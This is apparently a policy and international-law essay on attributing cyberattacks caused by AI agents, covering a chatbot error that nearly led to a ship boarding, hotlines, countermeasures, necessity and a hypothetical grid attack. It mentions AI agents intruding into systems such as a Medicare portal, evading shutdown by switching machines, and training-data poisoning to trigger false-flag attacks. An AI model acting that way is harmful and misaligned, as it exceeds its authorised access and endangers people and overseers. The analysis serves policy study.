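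An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that this format apparently made the analysis look like ordinary intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials checked the underlying material and found the mistake.

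One of CNN's sources may have exaggerated in saying that the report "almost started a war". Boarding a ship is far short of war, and China would have had strong reasons to settle for an apology. The account also depends on four anonymous people, and the US military did not respond to questions about it. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

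The episode matters for attribution because investigators already use AI in the same way, as Hugging Face did when it reconstructed the July intrusion. A model asked who was behind an attack could give a wrong answer, and a second request could have that answer reworded as a "high confidence" assessment. Confidence levels are useful only if someone has weighed the sources. CNN reported that the US military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

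The Lowy Institute compares the case with that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. The comparison makes the system look slightly better than it was, because Petrov had only minutes, while the officials in 2026 had at least enough time to get aircraft into the air before anyone checked the source.

### The case that governments will hold back

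Sceptics can point out that governments have been misled, attacked and provoked in cyberspace for decades and have very rarely answered with military force. American prosecutors responded to NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer with criminal charges, and to QTFY's attacks by seizing websites. Taiwan's government didn't publicly name a country after agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The usual counterexample is Israel's bombing in May 2019 of a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

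Harding, a critic of American restraint, provides some of the best evidence of it in *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*, which told Congress that American responses to cyberattacks had been "muted". Iran's Revolutionary Guard attacked American water plants in November 2023, and officials raised fresh alarms about the Volt Typhoon campaign the same year, but Harding complained that both received little attention.

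States have used cyber operations to avoid fighting. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) gives two examples. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia responded with economic threats and denial-of-service attacks, which flood websites with traffic. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, the United States carried out a limited cyber operation instead of an air strike. These cases show that governments treat hacking as a mild way to retaliate. They are weaker evidence of how governments respond to being hacked.

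The accidents of 2026 also did not escalate, and the companies disclosed them. Even Australia, which had reason to be angry that OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare breach, responded with a review and did not retaliate against the United States.

This is good evidence that a small intrusion traced to the wrong party won't usually cause a conflict, but weaker evidence about a serious intrusion. The accidents killed nobody, and the best-documented ones involved American companies whose victims were in friendly countries. In the Medicare case, the operator confessed before the victim had noticed anything. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory shut down an Australian hospital, restraint would be much harder, particularly if the two governments were already in a dispute.

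The past may also be a poor guide because attacks have been mild. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber operations have nearly always had limited, tactical effects, partly because sophisticated attacks need many experts. AI agents reduce that need. If attacks become more damaging, governments may stop treating them as a mere nuisance.

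Governments could also abandon their current restraint. Harding wants the United States to announce that it will assume "destructive intent" behind any cyberattack on critical infrastructure and respond accordingly, with economic or military measures if need be. It is sensible to try to deter states that have learned to expect no response. But a government that followed this policy strictly would treat an accident caused by an AI agent at a power plant as a deliberate attack. An exception for accidents would help only if officials could recognise them in time, and it would give attackers a reason to disguise attacks as accidents.

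A wrong attribution seems unlikely to start a conflict by itself. The danger is much greater when people have died, the suspect is already a rival in a crisis, and leaders think another attack is coming. All three conditions were present in RAND's scenario and in the CSIS games where players voted for war on weak evidence. In the real cases of 2025 and 2026, at least the first condition, deaths, was missing.

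### Buying time

A rough calculation shows why time is so valuable. Suppose a government thinks retaliating against an innocent state would be four times as bad as leaving a real attack unanswered. If it can only retaliate or do nothing, it should retaliate when it is more than 80% sure of the culprit. At 85%, retaliating now has an expected harm of 0.6 (a 15% chance of a harm of 4), while doing nothing has an expected harm of 0.85 (an 85% chance of a harm of 1).

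But suppose a week's investigation would settle the attribution. Waiting is then better than retaliating unless the delay does more than 60% as much harm as never responding. If the investigation has only an even chance of success, waiting is still better as long as the delay does less than 30% as much harm as never responding. So a government that is confident enough to act may still do better to wait.

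This also explains why the fear of further attacks made RAND's players more aggressive, since each expected attack makes delay more dangerous. Delay is less dangerous if officials have already taken steps that make sense whoever is responsible, such as isolating the vulnerable systems. The other remedies mostly work by getting the same information sooner.

#### Hotlines

Players in RAND's game wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI agents before any crisis, so that people on both sides would be familiar with the threat. Similar arrangements exist for cyber incidents. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to set up a direct line between the White House and the Kremlin, and in 2024 the UN opened a directory of national contacts for serious incidents. Kenya and Chile could use the UN directory without negotiating anything.

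A hotline between governments works only if someone answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A hotline is also less useful if the official who answers doesn't know whose agent is involved. On 18 June 2026, nobody in Washington could have told Australia whose agent was in the Medicare portal, because OpenAI itself didn't know. Each government would therefore also need a link to its AI companies, with staff who can search logs at night. Shamir and colleagues found that European officials wanted developers to share information regularly, and suggest that public funding and contracts would give governments the leverage to get it.

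In a severe case, officials may be unable to trust their ordinary communication channels. One RAND group pointed out that agents spread across the world's telecommunications networks could have compromised these channels, so officials would need a secure alternative.

A guilty government can also lie over a hotline. The caller can partly test what it says by asking it to have the agent stopped. If the attack ends within minutes, the caller learns that somebody on the other side could control the agent, though that doesn't prove the attack was deliberate. If the attack continues, the caller learns very little.

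#### Prompt admission

If an operator quickly admits an accident, it removes most of the danger that the wrong state or operator will be blamed, though a suspicious victim may still doubt that it was an accident. An admission is more convincing if it comes before the victim complains, includes the full session record and lets outsiders check it. OpenAI partly did the last of these by bringing in CrowdStrike. To fake such an admission, a state would have to prepare a false record in advance and reveal its own access.

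The main weakness is that the operator has to know. Either of the delays in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases would have been far too long after 26 deaths in Los Angeles. Fear of liability could lengthen such delays, unless the law let a company give early, confidential notice of a suspected accident and barred courts from treating that notice as an admission of fault.

#### Shared investigation

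Rival states would find it much harder to compare evidence than Hugging Face and OpenAI did, because the logs might reveal how their intelligence services work, and each state would suspect the other of tampering. They could instead exchange something narrow for the other side to search for, as in the canary protocol. In some cases, this would settle whose agent it was without exposing much else.

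Agreeing in advance on what counts as good evidence would also help. The Stimson Center (2025), another Washington think tank, recommends common standards of evidence, transparent attribution practices, and clearer statements from states about which acts they would regard as crossing a line. But the governments whose agreement matters most disagree about whether an accuser must show its evidence.

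A joint finding also persuades mainly the countries that took part in the investigation. After an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in 2010 and killed 46 sailors, South Korea brought in experts from countries including the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. They concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk it. North Korea denied this, and China, which had not taken part, declined to endorse the finding. South Korea cut most trade with the North but did not retaliate militarily.

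Bringing the suspect into the investigation is risky if the attack was deliberate. The victim's evidence would show the attacker which of its actions were noticed and which were missed, and this is what the attacker most wants to know. Kenya could reduce the risk by asking for Chile's records before offering its own, or by having both countries give their records to a third country that reports only the matches.

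## What a state may do before it knows who is responsible

How much a government must prove about who is responsible depends on how it wants to respond, and some responses don't require it to identify anyone. Waiting for better evidence is often wise, but a government whose hospitals are losing power may not be able to wait a week.

| Response | Must another state be responsible? | What the government must be able to show | If it blamed the wrong state |
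|---|---|---|---|
| Defending its own networks | No | Nothing about the attacker | Usually owes nothing |
| Unfriendly but lawful acts | No | Nothing, as a matter of law | Owes nothing, but may damage relations |
| Necessity | No | A grave and imminent danger, and no lawful way to avert it | The plea doesn't depend on blame, though it may owe compensation |
| Countermeasures | Yes | A wrongful act by the state it targets | Has broken the law itself and owes reparation |
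| Self-defence | Disputed when the attackers are private | An armed attack, and a need for force | Has probably used force unlawfully |

### Defensive and unfriendly measures

Kenya can disconnect the port's database, replace its passwords and block hostile addresses without knowing who or what is behind them. These steps affect its own systems, so a mistake mostly inconveniences Kenya.

Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. In *The Plea of Necessity*, Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) expect most responses to hacking to take this form. Their examples include the American expulsion of Russian diplomats after Russia's interference in the 2016 election and the European Union's first cyber sanctions, a travel ban and asset freeze imposed on six people and three organisations in 2020.

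A state may expel diplomats without giving a reason, so expelling the wrong country's diplomats breaks no rule, although that country will probably expel some in return. Sanctions need more care because freezing a foreign government's own money may break a treaty, in which case the freeze is lawful only if it qualifies as a countermeasure.

### Countermeasures

Under Article 22 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a valid countermeasure is not wrongful. Articles 49 to 54 set the conditions:

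- The injured state may act only against the state responsible for the wrong, and only to make it stop or repair the damage. Punishment is not a permitted aim.
- The measure must be proportionate to the injury. It must not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with the inviolability of diplomats and embassies.
- The injured state should choose a measure that it can reverse, as far as possible, and end it once the other state complies.
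- It must first call on the other state to comply, then announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. In an urgent case it can skip the announcement and the offer.

Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that lawyers disagree about how far these conditions bind all states as customary law. Britain, for example, doesn't accept that it must always give notice before responding to a covert cyber operation, according to CCDCOE. A warning could let the attacker protect its systems and reveal what Britain can do.

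A government that takes countermeasures bears the risk of being wrong about who is responsible. Suppose Kenya concludes that Chile's government ordered the break-in at the port and suspends a treaty that lets a Chilean airline fly to Nairobi. It later emerges that the broker acted alone and that Chile had taken reasonable care to prevent such harm. Kenya has then broken the treaty, because Chile had broken no obligation that would justify suspending it. Kenya must restore the flights and compensate for the losses, and if it refuses, Chile may take countermeasures of its own.

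Kenya's sincere belief would not excuse it. In a 1978 dispute over air services, an arbitral tribunal wrote that each state establishes its own legal situation for itself, but it also found that the United States was responding to an actual breach of the agreement by France. The International Law Commission's commentary therefore rejects the idea that an unjustified belief would have been enough.

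Correctly attributing an attack to one state doesn't make a countermeasure lawful against others. If Chile had ordered the attack and Kenya disabled a server in Singapore to stop it, Kenya would still need a justification for what it did to Singapore. Many states couldn't carry out such an operation alone. Arimatsu and Schmitt report that Estonia accepts countermeasures taken by other states on a victim's behalf and France rejects them.

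### The plea of necessity

A state can plead necessity without knowing who attacked it, because the plea depends on the danger rather than the attacker's identity. Under Article 25, the state must show that breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community. The plea also fails if the obligation excludes necessity or the state contributed to the emergency.

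*The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann 2023) gives the example of malware that is raising the pressure in a Norwegian gas pipeline and will burst it within hours. Technicians trace the commands to a server near Moscow but can't tell who owns it. Under Norway's stated view, Norway could destroy the server without showing that Russia ran the operation or failed to prevent it, if the conditions for a plea of necessity are met. Sweden, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland also accept that the plea can apply to cyber emergencies, though Sweden expects it to be available only rarely.

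Courts have nearly always rejected the plea of necessity, usually because the state had another option. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that Hungary did not have to abandon a dam project on the Danube, since it could have dealt with the environmental risks in other ways. A lawful alternative rules out necessity even if it costs more or is less convenient.

Some lawyers consider this test unfair because judges who know how a crisis ended can nearly always think of something else the government might have done. Lahmann thinks the problem is less serious for hacking, where there is usually one source and a short list of ways to stop it. A state could also prepare an emergency plan that escalates in steps from defending its own network to disrupting a foreign server. If the state followed the plan, Lahmann would give it the benefit of the doubt even if a later analysis found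 that a milder step would have worked. This seems fair, provided someone outside the security services had checked that the plan put the milder steps first.

The rule that a state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency is harder to apply. According to the Tallinn Manual, failing to protect a system doesn't bar the plea. Lahmann disagrees, because governments have repeatedly agreed that they should secure their critical infrastructure. On that view, a state that left a power station on its factory password might lose the plea. But Lahmann also sees a case for barring the plea only when the state was at fault, since poor states would otherwise be in a worse legal position than rich ones for lacking the same defences.

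The most severe limit on the plea of necessity protects other states. Arimatsu and Schmitt explain that a victim state cannot use the plea if its response would seriously impair another state's essential interest, even when the victim faces far greater harm. Experts also disagree about whether necessity can ever justify force. France's position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, is that measures taken under necessity remain peaceful.

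A state that successfully pleads necessity may still have to compensate others for their material losses. Article 27 leaves this question open. Without compensation, the state could shift the cost of its emergency to a country that did nothing wrong.

### Self-defence and the *Oil Platforms* case

Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. O'Meara (2025), in *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context*, treats necessity and proportionality as further requirements that are essential to what a state may do in response.

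It is unclear which cyber operations count as armed attacks. On the usual view, from the Nicaragua judgment, only the gravest uses of force do, though the United States thinks any use of force is enough. Ireland accepts that seriously impairing critical infrastructure can be a use of force even without physical damage, but such an operation isn't necessarily an armed attack.

Lawyers also dispute whether the right of self-defense applies only when the attacker is a state. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, in the *Texas Law Review*, treats it as applying against private attackers too. Arimatsu and Schmitt note that many governments took this view after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that the International Court of Justice has since seemed uncomfortable with it.

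The court's judgment in *Oil Platforms* (2003) shows how hard attribution can be even with physical evidence. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker flying the American flag. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. The following April, the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine. The United States attacked more platforms, and Iran later sued.

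The United States argued that the missile had come from territory that Iran held, and offered satellite images and expert evidence. The judges found this insufficient. As for the mine, the United States showed that other mines moored in the same area had serial numbers matching those of known Iranian mines. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and both Iran and Iraq had been laying mines during their war. The United States had the burden of proving that Iran had attacked it, and failed to do so.

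Iran won no compensation, because it had sued under a treaty protecting commerce between the two countries and the court found that the attacks had not interfered with that commerce. The judges never said how much proof would have been enough. But American investigators had missile evidence, mines and 16 years to prepare their case, which is much more than a government would have if it relied on Russian comments in an agent's code.

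### Force that an AI system starts by mistake

An AI system could decide that an attack has begun and respond before anyone has checked. States might want this for missile defence, where a human decision could come too late. Lawyers disagree about whether a state automatically breaks the law if its system is wrong.

On the strict view, self-defence requires a real armed attack, so a mistake is no excuse. *Oil Platforms* gives this view some support, because the court held that the need for defensive force is objective and leaves the state no margin of discretion. A more lenient view is that an honest and reasonable mistake might be excusable. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the United States suggested that such a mistake might not make it legally responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree. The lawyer Marko Milanovic has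 tentatively supported a narrow version of this rule, for on-the-spot decisions with no time to deliberate.

An AI system makes the second view harder to apply because it may fire when no officer has formed any belief. A court would have to ask whether the state acted reasonably earlier, when it trained, tested and deployed the system. A careful state would at least use good data, test the system in realistic conditions and review its legality. Some lawyers would also require the state to test the system against friendly hackers and other autonomous systems, and to deploy it only if the results give very high confidence.

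The stricter standard seems right, since the state chose to remove the human check and can test the system for as long as it likes. An enemy might also mount a false flag operation by corrupting the system's training data so that it attacks a third country. A state that hadn't tried to prevent this would struggle to call its mistake reasonable.

If a state's system automatically disables whatever machine a cyberattack seems to come from, that machine may well belong to someone innocent. Automatically blocking the traffic is much easier to justify, because an error does less harm and the state can undo it.

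### How much proof, and who sees it

No single standard of proof applies to all these responses. Chen and colleagues describe four that courts use. The lowest is prima facie evidence, which is enough to support a claim unless somebody rebuts it. Next come the preponderance of evidence, which means a claim is better supported than its opposite, and then clear and convincing evidence. The highest is proof beyond reasonable doubt. CCDCOE describes a test that requires factual claims to be substantially more likely than not to be true, which matches the clear and convincing standard.

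The prevailing view is that governments should use a sliding scale, with more proof required for a more severe response. Evidence that justifies a private warning might not justify suspending a treaty. The Tallinn Manual also links the standard of proof to the gravity of the accusation. The two scales can conflict in an emergency, because the gravest attacks create the most pressure to act early.

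The European lawyers in Chen's group think international law sets no minimum standard of evidence outside a courtroom, and that the risk of acting unlawfully keeps states careful. The Chinese lawyers think a government must meet some threshold before it takes countermeasures or uses force, though they don't say exactly where it lies. Estonia asks for reasonable certainty, while Brazil insists that the difficulty of attribution is no reason to accept weaker evidence.

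If the government is right about who is responsible, its countermeasure is lawful on the European view and probably on the Chinese one, so these positions differ less than they seem to. The difference matters when a government guesses and happens to be correct, because the Chinese view would condemn the guess. This is an advantage of the Chinese view, since a rule that punishes only wrong guesses does little to deter a government that is confident it will never face a court.

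The two sides also disagree about unlawfully obtained evidence. A government may have to hack a foreign server to find out who used it, and this may be unlawful. The Chinese members think a government shouldn't base a public accusation or a response on such evidence. The European members think it may, if the attribution is correct, but that it remains responsible for the hacking. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain collected evidence by sweeping the mines from Albanian waters without Albania's permission. The court condemned the operation but used the evidence.

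Governments mostly want to keep the evidence behind their accusations private, because publishing it could expose an informant or show attackers how investigators caught them. None of the national positions that Chen and colleagues examined accepts a legal duty to publish it. Russia nevertheless argues that states shouldn't publicly blame another state without technical evidence, and a 2015 UN expert report recommended that they substantiate their accusations. Germany sees disclosure as a way to make an attribution more legitimate, but not as compulsory.

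The Chinese members warn that secret evidence makes a false accusation more likely. They have a point, since outsiders can't find mistakes in evidence they never see. But a state that runs covert hacking operations also benefits from a rule that makes its victims reveal how they detect the hacking.

An independent international body could offer a compromise. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and RAND researchers proposed a consortium of technical and legal experts without government members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a partial precedent. Its investigators concluded in 2020 that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, though Syria rejected the finding.

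Such a body would have no spies of its own, and governments would be reluctant to give it their best intelligence. It might do better when investigating harm by AI agents, because a provider could be more willing to show its logs to neutral investigators than to a foreign government. But its findings would come far too late to help during an attack.

### An attack on a power grid

Suppose an AI agent is opening circuit breakers across Kenya's power grid. Hospitals are running on generators with 12 hours of fuel. The agent's commands come from two servers in Iceland that someone rented with a stolen card. Nobody knows whether the operator is a criminal, a government or a laboratory that has lost track of a test.

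Kenya should first cut the grid's control systems off from the internet and have engineers operate the breakers by hand. If that restores the power, Kenya cannot invoke necessity to justify disabling the servers. Manual operation would fail if the agent had locked the engineers out of substations that they couldn't reach in time.

Kenya's next step is to ask Iceland to have the hosting company disconnect the servers and preserve their contents. If Iceland agrees, Kenya has a lawful solution and no need to hack the servers. If Iceland can act but refuses, Kenya could argue that Iceland has broken its duty of due diligence and take proportionate countermeasures, perhaps including disabling the servers. Iceland might reply that no such binding duty exists in cyberspace.

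Suppose it is a holiday weekend and, after six hours, nobody with authority has answered. Norway and others want to keep the plea of necessity for cases much like this one. The Dutch government counts the electricity grid among a state's essential interests, the danger to patients is grave and imminent, and Kenya has tried the lawful alternatives. To plead necessity, Kenya doesn't have to decide who the operator is or whether the attack is an accident.

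Kenya still has to find out what else the servers do. If they also run an Icelandic hospital's records system, shutting them down could seriously impair an essential interest of Iceland, and the plea would fail even if many more people were at risk in Kenya. Blocking only the agent's connections would be better than wiping the machines. Kenya also needs reason to think the measure will work, because an agent that keeps changing machines, as the ones at Hugging Face did, might start again elsewhere.

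If Kenya can't stop the agent itself, it might ask the United States to help. Arimatsu and Schmitt think the legality of such help may depend on whether necessity justifies the act or merely excuses the state in danger. If necessity only excuses Kenya, the United States may have no defence of its own. But if a third country could stop the agent lawfully, for example by supplying a way to unlock the substations, most of the Tallinn experts would expect Kenya to accept that help first.

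Force is harder to justify. Kenya could argue that the blackout is an armed attack because people may die if the generators run out. But bombing the data centre would harm a country that did nothing wrong, when a narrower cyber operation might stop the agent. To justify force against a suspected state sponsor, Kenya would have to prove that the state was responsible, which the United States failed to do in *Oil Platforms*.

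Kenya would probably want to copy the agent's files while it is inside the servers, to learn who sent the agent. Necessity covers only what is strictly needed to end the danger, and copying the files isn't needed to restore the power. If Kenya wipes the servers instead, it may destroy the best evidence of who was responsible. The safest course is to block the connections, tell Iceland immediately what it has done, and ask Iceland again to preserve the servers. Kenya can seek reparation once investigators know who is responsible, but it may have to compensate the hosting company's other customers before then.
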